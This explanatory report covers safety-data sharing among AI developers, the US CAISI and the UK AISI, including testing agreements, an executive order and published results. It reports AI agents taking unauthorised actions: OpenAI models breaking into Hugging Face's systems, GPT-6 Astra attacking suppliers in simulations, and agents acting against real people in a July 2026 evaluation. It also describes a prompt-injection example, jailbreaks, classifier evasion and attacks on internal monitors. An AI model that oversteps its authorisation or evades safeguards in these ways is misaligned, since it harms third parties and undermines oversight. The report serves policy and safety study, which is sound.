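# How AI developers, governments and outside researchers share safety data

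## What safety data is, who holds it, and how it is shared

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, also hold most of the evidence about those models' risks. They can examine a model before release, read the records of attacks on it and see what people use it for. Governments, rival companies and university researchers can do little of this unless a developer lets them. Some of this evidence now reaches outsiders through a mix of contracts, voluntary exchanges, public programmes and laws.

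### Models, safeguards and attacks

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Programmers train the model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They run it on very large amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the model acts on another. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, or train it further, without the developer's permission.

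Access to a model's weights is not enough to understand how the model works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey written by more than 100 experts, notes that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Most of what people know about a model's dangers therefore comes from observing how it behaves in tests, under attack and in ordinary use.

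Developers safeguard a model by training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs (often with smaller models, called classifiers, built for the purpose), and monitoring accounts for misuse. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Jailbreaks can be simple. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

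Prompt injection works differently, because the attacker may never use the system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides text in a CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one stream of text and predicts what should come next, with no internal distinction between commands and data. Older attacks on databases exploited a similar confusion, which programmers fixed by separating the two. David C thinks the problem may never be completely fixed in language models. If so, defenders will keep needing new records of attacks for as long as they use the technology.

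### The kinds of safety-relevant data

Safety-relevant data means anything that helps others judge or reduce an AI system's risks. This includes access to the model itself, because a tester who has it can produce new evidence instead of relying on the developer's. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort such access by depth. Outsiders with no access before release can test only the product the public already has. Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and read outputs. It can include more than customers get, such as the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning before it answers) or a reduced-safeguard model (a version with some or all safeguards removed). Grey-box access gives a tester part of the model's internals, through the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, some of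 its internal signals, or the option of training it further on the tester's own data. White-box access covers the weights and internal workings, though a developer can provide much of it through an interface, so that the weights never leave its servers.

Deeper access makes rare harmful answers easier to detect. Suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts. A black-box tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A tester who can read the word probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. Whether black-box access is ever enough for a serious evaluation is disputed. Some questions also require a different version of the model. Testing the public version cannot show what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model has the ability.

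Papers define these labels differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts chain of thought as grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after something has gone wrong, the typical grey-box investigator is a business that runs another company's model and holds the logs and prompts but not the weights. A contract that promises "grey-box access" therefore needs to list what the tester may see and use.

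Test results are the developer's own measurements of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Companies usually publish summaries, which are not enough to tell whether a low score on, for example, a weapons-related test reflects a real limit of the model or a weak attempt to find its abilities. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders need the full reports and transcripts to judge this. Outsiders can receive much less. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

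Attack records include red-teaming transcripts, successful jailbreaks and attempts that a filter caught. A method that works on one company's model may also work on another's, since Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that separately developed models can share weaknesses. An outsider can test this by trying a known jailbreak on several public products. But each company sees only the attacks on its own systems, so nobody can track whether attackers actually reuse methods across companies unless the companies pool their records.

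Usage logs record what happens in ordinary conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to measure how often an AI assistant risks leaving people with false beliefs about their own situation. Software classified and summarised the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read users' chats. They found a severe risk of this kind in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, with higher rates in personal areas such as relationships. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, and an outside group could not have made the count without the company's logs. Privacy rules confined the researchers to single chats, so they mostly measured the potential for harm and could not follow what people went on to believe or do.

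Incident reports document cases in which a system failed or someone misused it. Bengio and colleagues name the lack of such reports as one reason why evidence is so limited on whether the safeguards companies rely on reduce harm in practice. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* says that a regulator who arrives after an incident typically starts with black-box access and needs the developer's cooperation to get more.

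Training data affects how to interpret nearly every test score, because a model may have seen the answers in training instead of working them out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 developers and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

Internal documents can show how a company uses its own AI systems, who monitors them and who can stop them, none of which can be learned by testing a model. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own, without human knowledge or permission. The four companies supplied their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start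 a small deployment of this kind but could not make it hard to shut down. METR could not have reached this conclusion from the models alone, because it also depended on the companies' monitoring. Brundage and colleagues list other internal material that an auditor might ask for, including board minutes, records of computing use, user complaints and interviews with staff.

### Why developers hold the data and hesitate to share it

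Most of this material is a by-product of building and running a model, so the developer holds it first. Outsiders cannot easily produce their own, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. They also say that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than any on the market.

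Voluntary publication fills little of the gap, and may be filling less of it than before. Wan and colleagues score companies out of 100 for how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may have come from the team rewriting its criteria and adding companies such as Alibaba and xAI, but some of it reflects a real drop in disclosure. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, published how much computing it used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Companies overall were most secretive about training data, computing, and the use and effects of their models after release.

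The most obvious reason companies withhold safety data is to protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator with grey-box access can use word probabilities to work out a model's size and aspects of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry know-how between them without meaning to. User privacy limits how a company can use conversation logs, and limits sharing them even more. Companies also have legal reasons for caution, because a record that a company knew about a flaw is useful both to its engineers and to anyone who later sues it. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit body supported by leading AI companies. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear that it will bring regulatory penalties, legal liability or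 a competitive disadvantage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes liability protection for companies that report in good faith, along with enforceable rules on who may see the material and for what purpose. Companies that share data with rivals may also fear antitrust scrutiny, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes a legal exemption to address this.

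Companies also withhold data for security reasons, because disclosure could hurt the public as well as the company. A transcript of a biological-weapons test may contain details about particular pathogens, and a working jailbreak is a set of instructions for defeating a safeguard. A risk that arises from spreading true information is usually called an information hazard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* mentions useful safety material that is too sensitive to release publicly for this reason. Finally, sharing takes staff away from other work, because they have to prepare the data, negotiate the terms and supervise the visitors.

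Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much weight these reasons deserve. Charnock and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements, controlled interfaces and practices from other industries can deal with most of the security and staffing problems. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep training data private, but note that secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. When a company refuses to share data, outsiders usually cannot tell which motive is behind the refusal.

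Sharing can also benefit developers. Outside testers bring methods that a company's own staff lack and may find dangers that the staff missed. Finding them before release costs less than finding them afterwards. Other companies' attack records let a developer repair a weakness before anyone exploits it. Brundage and colleagues add commercial reasons: customers and investors want assurance, insurers cannot price a risk they have no data on, and a favourable audit could help a company show in court that it followed good practice. Much of this is still a forecast. The FMF says that its first year of exchanges led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but its brief describes none of them. The transparency scores suggest a weaker incentive. All five FMF members that Wan and colleagues scored ranked in the middle, and the team guesses that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously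 low place but gain little from a high one.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum presented a way to distinguish them at a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
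|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Giving an authority awareness and oversight | Containing the harm and repairing the damage |
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all the parties | One way, usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |

If a company notices a new kind of jailbreak and warns its rivals before anyone has come to harm, that is information sharing. If someone uses the jailbreak to cause serious damage and the law requires the company to notify a government office, that notification is incident reporting. The engineers' work to block the attack is incident response.

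The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which takes no part in mandatory reporting, has practical reasons for keeping information sharing separate from it. If joining a sharing group could trigger a legal duty to report, companies would tell the group less. The greatest loss would be information about near misses, which are instructive but often fall below the threshold for a formal report. A duty to report also doesn't ensure that the office receiving the reports has the staff to act on them. These points are sensible, but the FMF is not neutral. Its members are among the companies bound by reporting laws, and it recommends that lawmakers define incidents narrowly and with those companies' input.

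The three categories also leave things out. A government laboratory that tests an unreleased model receives the model, which is more than an exchange of knowledge, and a university team with time on a public supercomputer receives the means to do its own experiments. Seven arrangements between them cover most of the ground:

- the US government's testing agreements with AI companies
- the UK AI Security Institute's access to unreleased models
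- the exchange among companies that the FMF runs
- shared datasets of red-teaming attempts and jailbreaks
- public research computing, such as the US National AI Research Resource
- access for independent evaluators and academic researchers
- incident reports to governments

Arrangements for sharing safety data differ in who provides the data, who receives it, what is shared, whether sharing is compulsory, and who may publish the result. A single arrangement can be open in some of these respects and restricted in others. In METR's exercise, four companies gave METR unusually rich information, but taking part was voluntary, and a company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information. The companies had no right to approve the final public report, but each could redact or anonymise its own unpublished information. METR says it also left out some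 unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

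## US government testing agreements with AI companies

The US government's access to unreleased AI models depends on the companies' consent, as METR's exercise did. Since 2024 a small office within NIST has signed agreements with frontier developers, tested their models and told them what it found. The office began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though nearly all the documents about the agreements use "CAISI". In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second channel for testing, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) has the deciding role. The rules for this channel are largely secret.

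### From two agreements to five

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced separate memoranda of understanding (MOUs) with OpenAI and Anthropic. An MOU is a written agreement to cooperate that usually creates few or no enforceable duties, and Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes these two as not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. It would work with each company to research how to measure and reduce risks, and would suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

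The agreements made under President Biden continued under President Trump. Trump repealed Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had led to the institute's creation, but the institute kept testing under its new name. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the government had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the administration's AI Action Plan and instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Neither source explains how the terms changed.

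CAISI also signs research agreements with organisations that do not build frontier models. A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists METR, the data company Scale AI, the research institute RAND and several universities among the partners. These agreements give CAISI private tests and proprietary data, which it can use on the models it receives from developers.

Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from company and government announcements. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, one of the fuller ones, describes joint work on adversarial assessments, which probe for unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse, and on shared datasets and procedures for running them. Even this announcement covers the purpose of the work more than its conditions. The table lists what NIST and the companies have announced and what their announcements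 leave out.

| Subject | Announced | Missing from the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Access before and after public release | How long before release, and for how long |
| Version of the model | Often one with reduced or no safeguards | Which models, and whether testers can examine their internal workings |
| Testers | CAISI and staff from other agencies, with classified testing possible | Which agencies get access to a given model |
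| Handling | Nothing specific | How long the government may keep transcripts and results, and how it must protect them |
| Results | Feedback and voluntary improvements | Who may publish, and whether a company can object |
| Withdrawal | The 2024 MOUs were not legally binding | What notice, if any, either side must give |

The missing terms on retention and publication would show how long records of a model's most dangerous abilities stay on government systems and whether the public could expect to read the findings. The announced details also became harder to find. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, removed without explanation a section of its website about the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements.

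### From a model's arrival to a repaired fault

An evaluation begins when a developer gives CAISI access to a model. According to NIST, developers often supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards. To test the safeguards themselves, CAISI needs a version with them switched on.

CAISI's own staff then run tests in the areas where the government sees the clearest security risks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and describes the office's job as leading unclassified evaluations. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where officials can use material they could not show to a company or put on an ordinary network, such as knowledge of how a foreign intelligence service works. However, officials cannot easily share some of the results outside those environments.

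Specialists from other agencies join through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the institute formed in November 2024. The taskforce brings together people who know how to test a language model and people who know which step in making a pathogen is hard, since few know both. CAISI chairs it, and in March 2026 NIST listed its members as the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War (the renamed Department of Defense), the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. By May, NIST counted participants from more than ten agencies. Their experts may take part in an evaluation, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. NIST has not explained how this feedback reaches the developer or who settles disagreements between agencies.

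The developer then decides what to do with the findings. It can retrain the model, change a filter, repair ordinary software or release the model as it stands. CAISI can test again after release, but it has no power to order a repair or hold a model back. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal obligation to listen to CAISI.

By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. This is good evidence that the agreements give CAISI real access. It is weak evidence of how thorough the work was, because NIST gave no breakdown by company, subject or depth, and a single model can account for several evaluations. NIST also did not count the faults that developers fixed as a result. Transformer estimates that CAISI has about $15 million a year for this work, including half of a $10 million loan spread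 over two years.

### What the testers found

The early agreements produced public results quickly. UK AISI lists two joint US-British pre-release tests from late 2024, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. The American team tested o1 on 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges, and it solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best earlier model tested. In the Claude test, the American team tried publicly known jailbreaks, most of which got past the model's built-in safeguards. The two institutes presented these as preliminary results from a short period of testing. The models are long out of date, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that a government can publish scores for a named American model without the developer leaving the arrangement.

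In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave their own accounts of later tests. OpenAI said that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. When the testers combined these flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the agent's session and act as the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic said it had given American and British testers several versions of the classifiers that guard Claude. The testers found ways to disguise requests so that the classifiers missed them, including a general-purpose jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign part of its defences instead of patching that one vulnerability.

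These accounts are the best public evidence that the arrangement makes products safer. They describe specific faults and repairs, and the ChatGPT Agent case required expertise in both ordinary software security and the unusual ways language models fail. But the companies chose what to disclose and disclosed it after the repairs, so these accounts would not include a serious finding that a developer disputed or did not fix.

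CAISI's fuller published reports now concern Chinese models, and one describes in detail how CAISI tests cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. The testers first gave Kimi K3 a public benchmark of 41 recent security flaws in the engine that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. The model had to turn each flaw into a working attack and received credit for each stage it reached. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models reached that stage for 20 of them on average.

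The testers then put Kimi K3 inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company. UK AISI and CAISI concluded more narrowly that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once someone had given it a way in.

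The testers switched off the filters and other system-level safeguards on the American models. The comparison therefore also shows what the leading American models can do without them, but mostly as an average across several models.

In June 2026 Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause made a report on a single American model much less likely. Republican senator Ted Budd asked for the decision to be reversed in a letter released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and noted that CAISI's work on Chinese models had warned businesses about unsafe products. The model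 assessments NIST has added to its publication list since then cover GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all Chinese models.

Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none by CAISI. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found less than the UK institute, its findings were classified, or the companies left them out.

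Some unclassified research is still published. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISI on topics with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and that the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. These results are useful for understanding the industry as a whole, but they can't replace the results of testing a particular model before release.

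### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order behind the pause, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. The White House published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed officials. Trump had dropped an earlier version in May. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, that draft would have given the government 90 days with a model, while the signed order allows up to 30.

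The order gave the agencies 60 days to build a set of classified tests for "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached that score, after consulting other officials. Commerce and NIST have only a consulting role in designing the tests, and the order does not mention CAISI. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology could fall outside them.

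The agencies had to design a voluntary framework in the same period. Under it a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

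In the text, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model. News reports often describe the period as running until public release, but the public launch may come later, so a developer could wait more than 30 days between handing over a model and selling it widely.

The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These requirements match companies' usual reasons for withholding data, but the order leaves their content to the framework. Under a standard clause, nobody can sue the government based on the order, so a developer that wants an enforceable promise must rely on a separate agreement or other law.

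Another part of the order addresses software flaws, which the new models find in large numbers. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Members would divide up scanning for flaws to avoid duplicating work, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which repairs to make and distribute first. Participation is voluntary. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the clearinghouse's value to depend on how many companies join and on the rules for sharing and disclosing what they find. Little about its work has become public.

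The order disclaims any power to require licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The framework is therefore nominally voluntary, but Wilson Sonsini notes that the disclaimer does not mention export controls, and that a model the NSA had labelled "covered" would be a strong candidate for them. The firm also finds that a developer would have little ability to challenge the label, because the standard is classified, the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate", and they have no deadline to respond.

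### The August framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August 2026 and decided not to publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials presented the framework to a larger group, which included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The companies could not photograph or scan the document, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes them as relying more or less on memory.

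Those restrictions went beyond what the order required. The order makes the cyber tests and the threshold secret but does not classify the framework. A White House official defended the decision to Axios, saying the government need not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified.

Attendees' accounts give only a partial picture of the framework. Semafor expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way. In September Axios reported that it had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. That gap had become conspicuous after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. People familiar with the framework also told Axios that they still did not know how to approach the government, who would review a model or exactly which models it covered. One source said the government had in effect told companies that they would know a new frontier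 model when they made one. If that is accurate, companies had agreed to the framework without being able to define the models it covered.

There is plenty of evidence that the government reviews models before release, but the documented cases predate the framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which took them off the market until the company had worked with the government to strengthen their security. CAISI seems to have tested a model days earlier, though Transformer judges that its results had little influence on the outcome. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it widely on 9 July after officials agreed. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model later that month.

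Less public information is available after August. In September a White House official told Axios that work with industry to carry out the framework was continuing, which suggests that at least part of it was not yet in operation. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it barred companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The question about sharing was somewhat urgent because the United States had asked companies to delay British access to new models, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic might do so. None of these accounts identifies a model that the NSA has labelled as covered or describes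 a completed 30-day review.

### Does secrecy bring companies in?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Companies can decline to take part or ignore what the testers tell them because the system is voluntary. Much of it is also secret, so outsiders cannot find out whether a company has done either, or whether the government treats rival companies alike. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch a mistake.

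The best defence of the agreements is that they have obtained access that no federal law compels companies to give. Five developers signed, and they have handed over unreleased models with the safeguards removed. They might have refused if CAISI's testing could lead to a published list of weaknesses or a regulator's fine. A flexible agreement also lets the two sides change the tests as models change, which would be harder under a detailed statute. Companies also have their own reasons to join. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* tells clients that early engagement may help them influence the choice of trusted partners and build credibility with security agencies.

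This defence is persuasive for only some kinds of secrecy. There is good reason to hide test questions, since a model might otherwise have been trained on them, and this is why Scale kept the DualChem questions private. Details of unrepaired flaws and companies' trade secrets should also stay private. But publishing who reviews a model, how long a review takes, which protections apply and how a company appeals would not reveal any of this information.

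Publishing test results does not appear to have driven any company away from the agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed after the government published scores for their models in 2024, and both later volunteered accounts of their own faults. Three more companies signed in 2026, before the pause on publication. This suggests that companies will join even if results may be made public, although the published material was fairly mild, and a company might react differently to a damaging report published against its wishes.

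Secrecy about the rules may reduce participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that firms outside the briefings would not opt in because they did not know what they would be agreeing to. The five developers that already have agreements can call CAISI, but a newer company with a capable model may not know whether the framework applies to it.

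There is also some doubt about how voluntary the system is. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, argues that the export controls on Anthropic showed every other developer what might happen if it refused the government. OpenAI's decision two weeks later to limit GPT-5.6 is consistent with this, although it could also have reflected real concern about the model. The center often criticises Trump, but Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, also criticised the unpublished framework. If companies take part because they fear export controls, confidentiality explains less of their cooperation than its defenders suppose. The case for published rules would also be stronger, because a company under pressure needs some way to show that officials have treated it unfairly.

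The Federation of American Scientists proposes a way to keep the tests classified while adding a check on the NSA. Government-funded research centres that already hold security clearances, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the standards for evaluating models, and federal agencies would keep the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The federation concedes that another layer of review would take time and money, but the centres already have the secure buildings, staff and government contracts.

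## The UK AI Security Institute's access to unreleased models

The British government also needs companies' consent to test unreleased models. It tests them through the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AISI has more than 100 technical staff but cannot demand access to a model or hold up its release. Most of the developers it works with are American, and in September 2026 the US government reportedly asked two of them to delay giving AISI access to their models.

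### Pledges and written agreements

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, where developers and governments agreed to work together on testing new models. It set up the institute that year, under the name AI Safety Institute (AISI), and by February 2024 AISI had begun testing models before their release. The summit pledges were not legally binding, and according to *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published by AISI, it still does not want to impose requirements on developers. AISI concentrates on the models it expects to learn most from, which it described in 2024 as those likely to match or beat the best general-purpose systems.

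The government has since put some of this cooperation in writing. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, mentions broad memoranda of understanding between the government and Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, each including a commitment to work with AISI. A partnership with Microsoft followed on 5 May 2026, the day Microsoft's agreement with the US testers became public. The partnership covers testing of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society can withstand AI's risks.

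The agreement with Google DeepMind is the clearest example of what a company may share besides a model. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) gives AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. It also provides for exchanging technical information about the models' abilities and effects, including signs that AI progress is speeding up, economic effects and new security risks. AISI could not learn all of this by testing one model at a time, since some signs of faster progress would appear first in a company's own research. The two sides also plan to research safety and security together and to work on using AI to find and fix weaknesses in the UK's computer systems.

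These terms take up one section of a much wider deal. *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government* (Kahn, 2025) led with the deal's plans for materials science and clean energy. The deal also covers AI in public services and a version of Google's Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. It runs for 36 months, is voluntary and not legally binding, and commits neither side to spending money. The text does not define "priority", set a minimum period for testing before release, or specify who may publish the results.

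Its clauses on data and procurement are more exact. The parties need a separate agreement before they process any personal data between them, and taking part must neither help nor harm Google in bidding for government contracts. The procurement clause guards against favouritism in awarding contracts. But a government that hopes for a company's help with schools and laboratories also has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, and the clause does less to address that.

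AISI and Google DeepMind also have a research memorandum of understanding. The company's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), describes sharing "proprietary models, data and ideas" and publishing the findings jointly. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes the sharing as two-way. The planned research covers how to monitor a model's chain of thought, how a model might harm a person's wellbeing while following instructions correctly, and how AI could change the economy. For the economic work, experts will score simulations of real jobs. Neither announcement specifies which data will be shared.

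### What the testing has found

By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models. Until then it had shared its results mainly with AI companies and within government, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* was AISI's first public account of what two years of testing had shown.

AISI has found that models can finish increasingly long tasks alone. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. The length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling about every eight months, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model to complete a task that normally requires a decade of experience. By May 2026 AISI had found that the doubling time for cyber tasks had fallen to a few months.

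AISI also studied how models affect what their users can do. Non-experts wrote plans for a laboratory procedure involving viruses, some using a frontier model and others using only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times higher for those with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A feasible plan does not guarantee a successful experiment, but AISI reports that novices with a model have also succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks.

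The results on loss of control were mixed. On 11 simplified tasks related to a model copying itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep it running. AISI had not caught any model deliberately underperforming in its tests without being told to.

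In one evaluation, AISI compared the safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. Its experts posed as attackers and looked for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of forbidden request. They concentrated on biological misuse, which companies guard against more heavily than most other kinds, and timed how long it took to find an attack that made the model comply at a high rate. This took 10 minutes for the first model, because a publicly known weakness still worked on it, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new attack. AISI estimates that the second took about 40 times as much effort.

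That is real progress by one developer, but weak evidence about the industry. The comparison involves only two models, and the ratio might have been much smaller if the first developer had fixed one known weakness. AISI also found that basic jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, and that protection was usually weaker outside biology. It eventually found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. More capable models were not reliably safer, since general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack in data from a public attack competition.

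The *Trends Report* does not name the models it compares, so a customer could not use it to choose the better-defended one. AISI has named models in other publications. In spring 2026 it published separate cyber results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. CAISI's recent assessments cover only Chinese models, so AISI is the better public source on American ones.

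AISI has also attacked the internal monitors that frontier developers use to watch their own AI systems, and it described early lessons from this work in July 2026. Beaumont says that joint biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. He does not say how many the companies fixed, but both described fixes in 2025, which suggests that at least some of this work changed their products.

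### The incident of July 2026

AISI's access caused problems in July 2026, when AI agents in a cyber evaluation took unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes the incident in fair detail.

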